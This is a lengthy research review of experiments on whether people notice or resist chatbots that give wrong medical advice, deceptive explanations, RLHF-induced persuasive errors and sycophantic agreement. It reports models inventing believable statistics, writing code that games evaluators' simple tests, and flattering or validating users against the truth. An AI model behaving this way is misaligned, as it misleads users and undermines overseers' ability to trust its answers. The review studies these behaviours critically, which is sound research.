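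The experiment is better evidence that clear writing impresses lay readers than that they will accept dangerous advice. An answer counted as low in accuracy if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of the answers in that group were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that GPT-3 had written them. When six other physicians rated the AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The doctors' answers were forum posts, some full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than GPT-3's.

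People did considerably better in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, which included ten correct answers and five incorrect ones. Between 62% and 87% of participants agreed that each correct answer was accurate, compared with 11% to 36% for the incorrect ones. They were best at rejecting bad advice about heartburn and worst at rejecting bad advice about a headache with disturbed vision. Only 42% rejected the incorrect answer about chest pain, and 31% were neutral. Trust in the advice was not significantly related to participants' age, confidence in understanding health information or experience with medical chatbots.

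This survey is also limited, because Denecke and Gabarron classified the answers as accurate or inaccurate themselves, without a clinician's review, and participants reported only what they would do in a hypothetical case. In both experiments, the researchers asked participants directly whether the advice was accurate or valid, which gave them a reason for doubt that most chatbot users lack.

### False reassurance about symptoms

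A chatbot that gives medical advice can err by alarming someone unnecessarily or by wrongly telling them to wait. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* explains that unnecessary alarm mainly leads to extra use of health services, while false reassurance can delay or prevent life-saving treatment.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found one clear case of this more dangerous error. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to use one of three chatbots or whatever method they would normally use at home, usually an internet search. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, chose one of five responses ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

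Two users described nearly identical symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither user could have known that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

False reassurance doesn't seem to have been the typical effect, though. Participants tended to underestimate how urgent their cases were with or without a chatbot. If anything, GPT-4o users leaned towards more urgent care than the control group, although the difference wasn't significant.

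More generally, people benefited little from using the chatbots. When the researchers gave the models the full cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right response 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right response less than 44% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming conditions.

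Part of the reason is that users often left out important symptoms and struggled to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. Of the conditions the chatbots mentioned, 34% were correct, compared with 39% of those participants finally listed, so participants chose only slightly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which suggests that users may rely on a chatbot's tone when they have no better way to choose.

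*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* also found no overall benefit from ChatGPT in a randomised trial. Participants judged what care a case needed, consulted either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and then judged it again. Accuracy barely changed in the ChatGPT group, from 54.8% before to 54.2% after. The clearest effect of ChatGPT was to make people more cautious. They correctly identified 16% of self-care cases before consulting it and 8% after.

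The trial also gives some idea of how often people resist wrong advice after forming their own view. In 29 cases, participants were right at first and then got incorrect advice from Ada. They kept their correct answer in 21 (72%). Users who have already formed an opinion have some grounds for suspicion when they notice that the advice contradicts it.

But the same opinion can leave a user vulnerable to error when the chatbot agrees with it. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 people, most of them under 35. In each of eight cases, participants read a list of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then heard an AI recommendation and decided again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that half agreed with the participant's choice and half didn't. The AI's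 agreement was therefore unrelated to whether a diagnosis was correct.

When the AI agreed with participants' diagnoses, their confidence rose by an average of 0.96 points. When it disagreed, they changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time, but their average confidence hardly moved. Using a humanlike or machine-like voice made no difference, even though participants rated the humanlike voice as more trustworthy.

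Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports existing beliefs. The results also fit a simpler explanation. People who assume the AI is competent have good reason to feel more confident when it agrees with them, and participants who changed their diagnosis were rating their confidence in a different answer. Confidence did fall, by 0.36 points, among participants who kept their diagnosis despite the AI's disagreement. Either way, someone who wrongly thinks a symptom is harmless will feel more certain after a chatbot agrees.

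None of these participants had to live with the consequences of their decisions. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment with real patients. Those with access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their care and said they were less likely to follow medical advice. It is unclear whether this harmed them, since a patient who ignores a doctor may miss useful treatment or avoid an unnecessary prescription. The researchers observed a reduction in prescribing and couldn't rule out that some of it was appropriate.

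### The same advice from a colleague or a health department

The closest test of a chatbot that wrongly discourages care involved health workers instead of patients. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) interviewed 61 community health workers, known as ASHAs, in rural Rajasthan, India, in August 2024. ASHAs are women recruited from their own communities to support mothers and newborns. They advise families about vaccinations and hospital births but can't compel them to comply.

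The researchers showed them screenshots of four imaginary WhatsApp chatbots. All four gave the same medical information but attributed it differently:

- Info-Bot stated the advice without a source.
- ASHA-Bot described what most local health workers did, for example "84% ASHAs in your block".
- ASHA-Friend-Bot told a story about a fellow health worker.
- Health-Dept-Bot cited official guidelines in formal language.

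Each worker saw four questions with answers and said whether she would follow the advice. Two had a clear answer in official guidance, and the other two were harder to settle in practice, for example because a family objected to the recommended care. About half of the chatbots' answers were wrong, and some of these discouraged care. One was that workers should stop recommending a hospital birth if the family resisted, and another was that a child who missed the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months shouldn't receive it later.

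The table shows how often workers said they would follow right and wrong advice.

| Chatbot | Clear case, right advice | Clear case, wrong advice | Ambiguous case, right advice | Ambiguous case, wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Info-Bot | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| ASHA-Bot | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| ASHA-Friend-Bot | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Health-Dept-Bot | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

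Workers accepted wrong advice from ASHA-Friend-Bot in 18 of 20 clear cases and all 16 ambiguous ones, but from Health-Dept-Bot in only one of 11 decisions (9.1%). With so few decisions, the true rate for Health-Dept-Bot could plausibly be as high as 40%. Even so, the difference between the bots is unlikely to be due to chance.

In interviews, workers said that the official voice's formal style made them stop and check its advice against what they knew. "I slowed down and compared," one recalled. Another said of advice that ASHA-Friend-Bot had confirmed in a friendly way, "It was just a quick yes." The worker who saw the false claim about the vaccine had never heard of such a rule, but she accepted it because another health worker had supposedly given the same advice. She thought it might be an update that she hadn't been trained on.

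The chatbots' claims also differed in how easily workers could check them, which may explain part of the result. Workers had learned the health department's guidelines in training, so they had reason to be suspicious when Health-Dept-Bot misquoted the guidelines, but they couldn't know what an unnamed colleague had told a family. If this explanation is right, an official tone might offer much less protection to people who don't know the official rules, including most patients.

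Training alone did little to protect the workers. Across all four chatbots, they accepted 58.7% of wrong advice in clear cases, where their training covered the answer, and 61.7% in ambiguous ones. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that ambiguity made it harder to tell right advice from wrong, but a difference of three percentage points is weak evidence in a study this small. The workers seem to have used what they knew mainly when something prompted them to.

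The workers also preferred the chatbot that misled them most. ASHA-Friend-Bot won 53 of its 61 comparisons with other chatbots, while Health-Dept-Bot won only 11. They liked being able to ask about embarrassing topics or admit mistakes without a supervisor scolding them. A developer who relied on user preferences would have chosen the chatbot with the worst calibration.

### Explanations for false verdicts

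Chatbots can also make a false claim more convincing by giving reasons for it. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 1,192 people in the United States 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation GPT-3 had written for that verdict.

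Deceptive explanations strengthened the effect of wrong labels on belief in headlines, but the labels alone had the larger effect. For false headlines, a wrong label alone increased belief by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added 0.32 points. For true headlines, a wrong label reduced belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation reduced it by a further 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed participants' ratings of headlines more than honest ones did, by an estimated 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect participants' initial ratings. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has little room to raise their rating but plenty of room to lower it.

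One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation mentioned a nationwide bus tour with its own slogan and a stop in Raleigh. Such details can look like evidence to readers who can't quickly check them. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may also make deceptive explanations persuasive, but they didn't test this.

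They tested whether an explanation's logical validity mattered. An explanation is valid if its verdict would have to be correct whenever the explanation is true. It would be invalid, for example, to conclude that the television channel Newsmax plans to expand because it has supported Donald Trump. Invalid explanations reduced belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.35 points compared with valid ones, about as much as deceptive explanations had added to the effect of a wrong label. For true headlines, the effect of invalid reasoning wasn't statistically significant.

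Flawed reasoning gives readers grounds for suspicion even if they know nothing about the topic, and some participants apparently noticed it. It's less clear who resisted better. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the ability to reject a tempting but wrong first answer, weren't significantly less affected. People who trusted AI more were influenced more by wrong labels, but explanations didn't significantly widen the gap. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe the headline after a deceptive explanation. They may have overestimated their knowledge, which the researchers didn't test independently.

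The results from the trivia half of the experiment call for some caution. One printed example labels the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so participants who accepted the "deceptive" explanation were right. This item doesn't affect the estimates above, which come from the news headlines.

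### Training on human approval

Danry and colleagues used deliberately deceptive explanations. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether ordinary training could unintentionally make wrong answers more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to score well. If raters approve of wrong answers that sound right, the model can improve its score by producing more of them.

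Wen and colleagues tested models before and after such training on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

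The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct. To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training score | False positive rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
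| Programming, two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first version of the reading task, evaluators caught 59% of errors before the models were trained and 35% afterwards. In all three set-ups, they approved more answers after the training, although the models had barely become more accurate.

These evaluators had more reason to be suspicious than most chatbot users, because their job was to find errors. They didn't become less careful after the models were trained. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. But the trained reading model argued more consistently, whereas before training it had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. It also invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder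 to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write, so the evaluators missed faults that more thorough tests exposed.

Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports that the original study's code cut the reading passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that scored the answers wasn't given the passages. Neither model could therefore learn much about which answers were correct, but the model writing the answers could still learn to sound persuasive. The code also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

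Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original set-up. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have incomplete information too, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

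Evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the experiment. They instead challenge the claim that standard RLHF produces such models. They retrained only one of the three set-ups, so the other two remain uncertain, although the code for those two has similar problems.

Training on approval can reward misleading answers, and this has reportedly already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a large increase over the original model. In a product recommendation test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The experiment measured ratings and language, so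 it doesn't show how many people would have believed the misleading answers.

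## Whether users notice flattery and unearned agreement

Studies disagree about whether people notice when a chatbot flatters them, although this should take less expertise than catching a false medical claim. In one experiment, students used a chatbot that endorsed their mistakes and another that corrected them, and half saw no difference between the two. In another, people asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy very clearly distinguished agreeable ones from challenging ones. On Reddit, ChatGPT users complain about flattery and share ways of testing for it.

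### A chatbot that agrees with wrong diagnoses

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning two short programs to repair, each with four planted mistakes. One program trained a model to predict who earns a high income, and the other to predict which wines are good. For each program, participants wrote down what they thought was wrong and then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. They used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and nobody told them that the two behaved differently.

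Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions read each message and gave both chatbots a list of the participant's likely misconceptions. The less sycophantic chatbot had no instructions for using the list and tended to correct the errors. The other was instructed to affirm the participant's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct them or suggest an alternative. If a participant asked for help with an irrelevant fix, it was supposed to supply the code.

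The researchers varied how much the chatbot agreed, but not how much it praised. The less sycophantic chatbot could also give compliments, as in the paper's example reply that begins "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions".

Participants closed an average of 49% of the performance gap between the broken model and a fully repaired one with the less sycophantic chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought similar numbers of misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally, but they spent 47% of their time acting on bad advice with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the other.

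Participants also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after the chat. When they had started out wrong, only the less sycophantic chatbot moved them significantly towards the truth. The number of statements they got right didn't differ significantly between the chatbots, so the main effect was on their confidence.

The gap would probably be smaller with a commercial chatbot. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that listing the misconceptions may have made the less sycophantic chatbot unrealistically good at correcting them. They also encouraged participants to start with their own theories, because the two chatbots gave similar answers to open questions.

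Despite the gap, participants rated the chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. This is weak evidence that they saw no difference, because the researchers planned a sample that could detect only fairly large effects (about 0.6 standard deviations). Participants did notice some of the consequences. They said the less sycophantic chatbot gave them more alternative ideas, and they thought their model had improved more with it.

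In the final interview, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed any differences. Twelve said no, five mentioned differences such as formatting or depth of explanation, and seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot reinforcing their ideas. The paper's headline figure, that 71% didn't notice the sycophancy, combines the first two groups. The boundary between the last two groups is a little unclear, because one of the five, whom the researchers counted as noticing only a difference in tone, also said that the less sycophantic chatbot "focuses more on the truth and reality". Because nobody used the same chatbot twice, there is no way to tell from the study how many people would have reported a difference where none existed.

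Some participants noticed a difference but blamed themselves. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked it open questions. Even a participant who said it "just validated my ideas" added "it could have been the way I prompted". This was a reasonable thought after two short conversations about two different programs.

Knowing about sycophancy in general didn't help participants much in noticing it either. When the interviewers raised the subject, 12 participants described chatbots outside the experiment that had contradicted themselves in order to agree, but eight of those 12 hadn't noticed the sycophancy in the experiment. Bo and colleagues also found no link between noticing it and either knowledge of machine learning or frequent chatbot use, though 24 people are too few to rule one out.

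### Rating somebody else's conversation

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* describes a questionnaire for conversations that have no right answer. In the study that established it, 291 people each read one conversation between a person and a chatbot about a personal or moral issue. The chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the person's view. Participants rated the chatbot's behaviour on a five-point scale.

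The sycophantic chatbots scored 4.09 on average and the challenging ones 2.70, a gap of 2.32 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen reader of a sycophantic conversation would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time. In a follow-up with 295 other people and different conversations, the gap shrank to 1.57 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to about 87%. The effect is still very large, but the drop shows how much the result depends on which conversations people read.

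The researchers grouped the eight statements in the final scale into three facets by checking which answers tended to go together.

| Facet | Statements about the chatbot | Gap between chatbots, first study (standard deviations) | Correlation with trust, first study and follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncritical agreement | Supported A's viewpoint; disagreed with A's points (reversed); questioned A's assumptions (reversed) | 2.17 | −0.01 and 0.02 |
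| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery; appeared eager to please A; prioritized getting in A's good graces | 1.85 | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation; appeared excited to engage with A | 0.46 | 0.24 and 0.25 |

People who saw more obsequiousness in a chatbot trusted it less, while those who saw more excitement trusted it more. The two roughly cancelled out, so the overall sycophancy score had almost no relationship with trust. The researchers suggest that people welcome enthusiasm as real engagement but find excessive deference off-putting. Agreement alone is weak evidence of a chatbot's quality because it can be appropriate or inappropriate.

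The wording of the statements probably contributes. Anyone who agrees that a chatbot "showed excessive flattery" has already decided that the praise was undeserved, and getting into someone's good graces implies an ulterior motive. The excitement statements imply neither. Excitement is also a poor sign of sycophancy, since the challenging chatbots scored 3.51 on it, not far below the sycophantic ones at 3.93. Because these are correlations, trust may have shaped the ratings. Someone who already likes a chatbot may see warmth in a line that another person finds grovelling.

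### How Reddit users say they spot it

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied people who had noticed sycophancy without a researcher asking about it. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community with 11.2 million members. Many of these users would have already heard of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model for many people, because it was too sycophantic.

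The most obvious sign of flattery was stock praise. Users complained about replies that opened with "Perfect" or "Beautiful" regardless of the question, and some saw closing offers of further help as another attempt to please. One user described screaming inwardly at the compliments that came before every technical answer.

Others ran tests:

- They submitted something they knew to be bad, such as a business plan with faulty logic, and waited for an objection.
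- They pretended to be somebody else to see whether the chatbot would support that person too.
- They asked the same question with a different slant and looked for a change in the answer.
- They gave the same prompt to a rival chatbot or an older version of ChatGPT, or checked the answer against a book or a web search.

Submitting a bad plan to test for flattery works only for people who can recognise a bad plan. Asking the same question from opposing sides is more useful to a novice. If a chatbot tells a tenant that the landlord is clearly wrong and tells the landlord the opposite, a user can see that at least one answer is unreliable without knowing the law. Comparing chatbots gives results that are harder to interpret, because a rival that criticises what ChatGPT praised may be more honest or just harsher.

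Many users who noticed sycophancy tried to suppress it. They told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, gave it a more critical persona or removed hints about the answer they wanted. For example, one user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general, without mentioning that you felt ill after eating one. Others learned to skip the compliments, switched to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One user who had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it abandoned the project after learning that the praise meant little.

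Some users liked the behaviour and described validation as a comfort during a mental health crisis or after a difficult relationship. One compared it to the unconditional acceptance some psychotherapists offer clients. Noshin and colleagues estimate that users expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in 9.96% of the discussions, serious concern in 9.46%, and a loss of trust in 1.29%. Another 7.97% were about custom instructions for reducing sycophancy.

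These percentages are very rough. The researchers produced them by counting words from prepared lists, a method that could easily count a sarcastic "Great, more flattery" as approval. Their 73 search terms for finding posts included "attitude", "letter" and "somewhat", which must have brought in many unrelated discussions. The near tie between approval and concern is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT users in general feel.

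Selection bias makes it impossible to estimate from these posts how many people notice sycophancy. Someone who takes a chatbot's praise at face value has no reason to start a thread about it. Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the public. No one checked whether the posters were right, so some may have mistaken deserved praise or sincere agreement for flattery.

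### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that people recognise sycophancy when a researcher asks about it but don't think of it otherwise. The scale's statements described what to look for, whereas Bo and colleagues asked only about differences in general. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) also found that direct questions produce clear answers. About 1,000 people read stories about conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by a chatbot's reply at one of five levels, from critical to gushing. Perceived sycophancy rose with the level, most sharply between polite support and openly taking the user's side.

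But users don't always notice sycophancy, even when asked about it. In an experiment with 266 people, some participants debated a controversial topic with a standard chatbot and others with one that had personal information about them (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond One-Way Influence*). The personalised chatbot shifted further towards the participant's position. When asked how sycophantic, or "overly agreeable", the chatbot had been, both groups gave ratings near the middle of the scale, with no clear difference between them.

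Even an explicit warning has little effect on how objective users think a chatbot is. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warned users, in a banner displayed throughout a conversation, that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations.

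Jiang's participants judged a chatbot they had talked with themselves, while the people who clearly told the levels apart were reading about someone else's problem. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* suggests that this difference matters, because people who think they are making sense will see agreement as appropriate.

The studies also differed in what participants had to work out. A reader can tell that B never disagreed with A without knowing whether A was right, and the scale's agreement statements require nothing more. Bo's participants could see that the chatbot agreed with them, but to realise that it shouldn't have, they needed to know that their diagnosis of the program was mistaken. They were using the chatbot because they didn't know what was wrong. One of the seven who noticed the agreeableness still said, "I can't really tell if they were giving me wrong info". This difference seems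 the best explanation for the conflicting findings, although no experiment has tested it by showing the same conversation to novices and experts.

Absorption in the task may have kept participants from noticing. One who saw no difference between the chatbots said that when you are "so stuck in your head", you keep following the same path and don't notice. The scale's readers, by contrast, only had to judge the conversation. But students who are struggling with a program also lack the knowledge to judge advice about it well, so Bo's experiment can't separate the effects of distraction and ignorance. People do sometimes notice flattery while working, as the Reddit user who wanted a plain technical answer did.

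Bo's sycophantic chatbot was extreme in one sense, so mildness alone doesn't explain why it was hard to notice. When the researchers tested the chatbots on 80 questions containing misconceptions, a language model acting as judge found the sycophantic one more validating 90% of the time. But participants mostly had only two to ten exchanges with it, and its sycophancy stood out only when they voiced a mistaken belief. The other chatbot was also friendly but made corrections. Readers in the scale study saw either a flatterer or a challenger, a larger contrast in manner that would be easier to see.

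Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide some evidence that people react when sycophancy exceeds the usual amount. Their 1,500 participants rated a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than a baseline chatbot that was already somewhat sycophantic. The researchers propose that users allow for the level they are used to and respond only to the excess. However, the lower ratings don't show that participants recognised the flattery, and participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) trusted a sycophantic chatbot more than a non-sycophantic one.

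The number of chatbots each person saw can't explain the conflict. Bo's participants saw both versions and could compare them, while each of the scale's readers saw only one, so Bo's participants should have been more likely to notice. Comparison may still help when the conversations are similar. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say that their choice had given the most objective advice. Bo's participants compared conversations about different programs, so they could attribute anything odd to the difference in programs.

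Users who aren't looking for sycophancy may be more likely to notice praise than agreement, but praise may be no easier to identify for users who are looking. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praise and agreement as separate behaviours, since a chatbot can echo a false claim without a compliment or compliment a user it is correcting. Bo varied only agreement, and so did not compare the two. Stock praise was the sign that Reddit users could spot without running a test, but in the scale's first study, uncritical agreement separated the chatbots slightly better than obsequiousness did.

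Even people with long experience of giving praise find it hard to judge whether praise is deserved. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, to say whether chatbots' replies contained excessive praise. The teachers had to consider the recipient as well as the words, since congratulations on a simple sum might suit a five-year-old but insult an engineer. Their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

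Recognising sycophancy doesn't necessarily protect people from it. At least two of the seven participants who described it to Bo and colleagues had relied on the sycophantic chatbot's bad advice. One of them spent several exchanges trying to fix irrelevant code that the chatbot had supplied in support of a wrong theory. This participant said afterwards that the chatbot did whatever people asked of it, but had gone along with it at the time: "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

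## Whether users trust and prefer chatbots that agree with them

Users can trust a flattering chatbot more, or go back to it, even when they don't notice the flattery. The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026. Participants preferred a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel to one that condemned them. Other experiments from 2026, which included a balanced or ordinary chatbot, suggest that this preference comes partly from a dislike of being opposed.

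### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how readily 11 language models approve of what users do. They gave the models 11,587 queries and calculated a rate for each model:

action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly approve of the user's action ÷ replies that explicitly approve or disapprove of it

| Type of query | Number | Human rate | Average for the models |
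| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher than humans |
| Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | none given | 47% |

The Reddit posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts that the community had ruled against.

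The paper's main figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This looks like the average of the three numbers in the last column, although the number for harmful actions isn't based on a comparison with humans. The 48% for personal advice appears to be a percentage-point difference, which would put the models' rate at about 87%.

The typical model took an explicit side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to the advice requests, and the rate excludes the other, ambiguous replies. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the ambiguous replies in other ways. They ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that companies have since replaced.

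### Trust in a chatbot that takes sides

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. The community had judged the posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Each participant read a reply that either defended or criticised the poster's behaviour. One experiment also varied the style of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI system had written it.

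In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots did.

The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were with the sycophantic replies. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

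| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
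| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In a live chat about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot raised participants' conviction that they were right by about 25%. It also lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing their own behaviour by about 10%. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. All of these differences are statistically significant.

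Sycophancy changed people's opinion of themselves more than their opinion of the chatbot. Trust rose by only about half a point, or 6% to 9% in the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages. The effects were smaller in the live chat than in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own conflicts than about ones they have just read about.

Participants trusted the advice more when they believed it came from a person, especially on moral trust, which was 1.09 points higher. But sycophantic advice changed their views of the conflict about as much whether they believed it came from a person or an AI. The experiments by Jones and colleagues found a similar mismatch between stated trust and influence.

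Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it was only echoing their own view. But in Cheng and colleagues' preprint, people who used the critical chatbot mentioned objectivity about as often, so participants don't seem to have given the sycophantic chatbot special credit for neutrality. Both chatbots' verdicts were set in advance, and participants understandably failed to distinguish between the two, since each person used only one and couldn't see its instructions.

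The trust results are harder to interpret because the critical chatbot was instructed to find the user's behaviour morally unacceptable. It wasn't an honest adviser either, and some of the people it criticised in the live chat may have behaved perfectly well. The gap in trust could mean that people reward agreement, punish unfair criticism, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval.

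### Agreement compared with an ordinary chatbot

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included a baseline chatbot, which makes it possible to see whether extra agreement wins any extra approval. They created four versions, or personas, of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini:

- The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy first, correct the user directly and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change.
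- The baseline persona had no added instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic persona looked for reasons to agree and raised concerns only gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona never contradicted the user and backed down whenever the user objected.

The researchers first tested the personas on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to make models repeat common misconceptions, while a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer over several turns. In a separate study, 200 people each talked with one persona about social media moderation, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, then rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The table gives each persona's final accuracy under pressure and the difference between its ratings and the baseline's.

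| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 81.9% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

The objective persona also scored 0.52 points lower than the baseline on trust. The two sycophantic personas, which were instructed to agree with everything, did not differ significantly from the baseline on trust, respect or satisfaction, though their satisfaction scores were slightly lower. With only about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a modest gain or loss.

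One likely reason is that the baseline was already very agreeable. On questions about language research with two possible answers, it sided with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, while a neutral chatbot would do so 50% of the time. The objective persona did so 54.8% of the time and the hard-sycophantic one 89.5%. When a user claimed to like a piece of work, the baseline also almost always gave warmer feedback on it. Users accustomed to this much agreement may have little use for more. The result fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people making decisions did not prefer a chatbot with added sycophancy.

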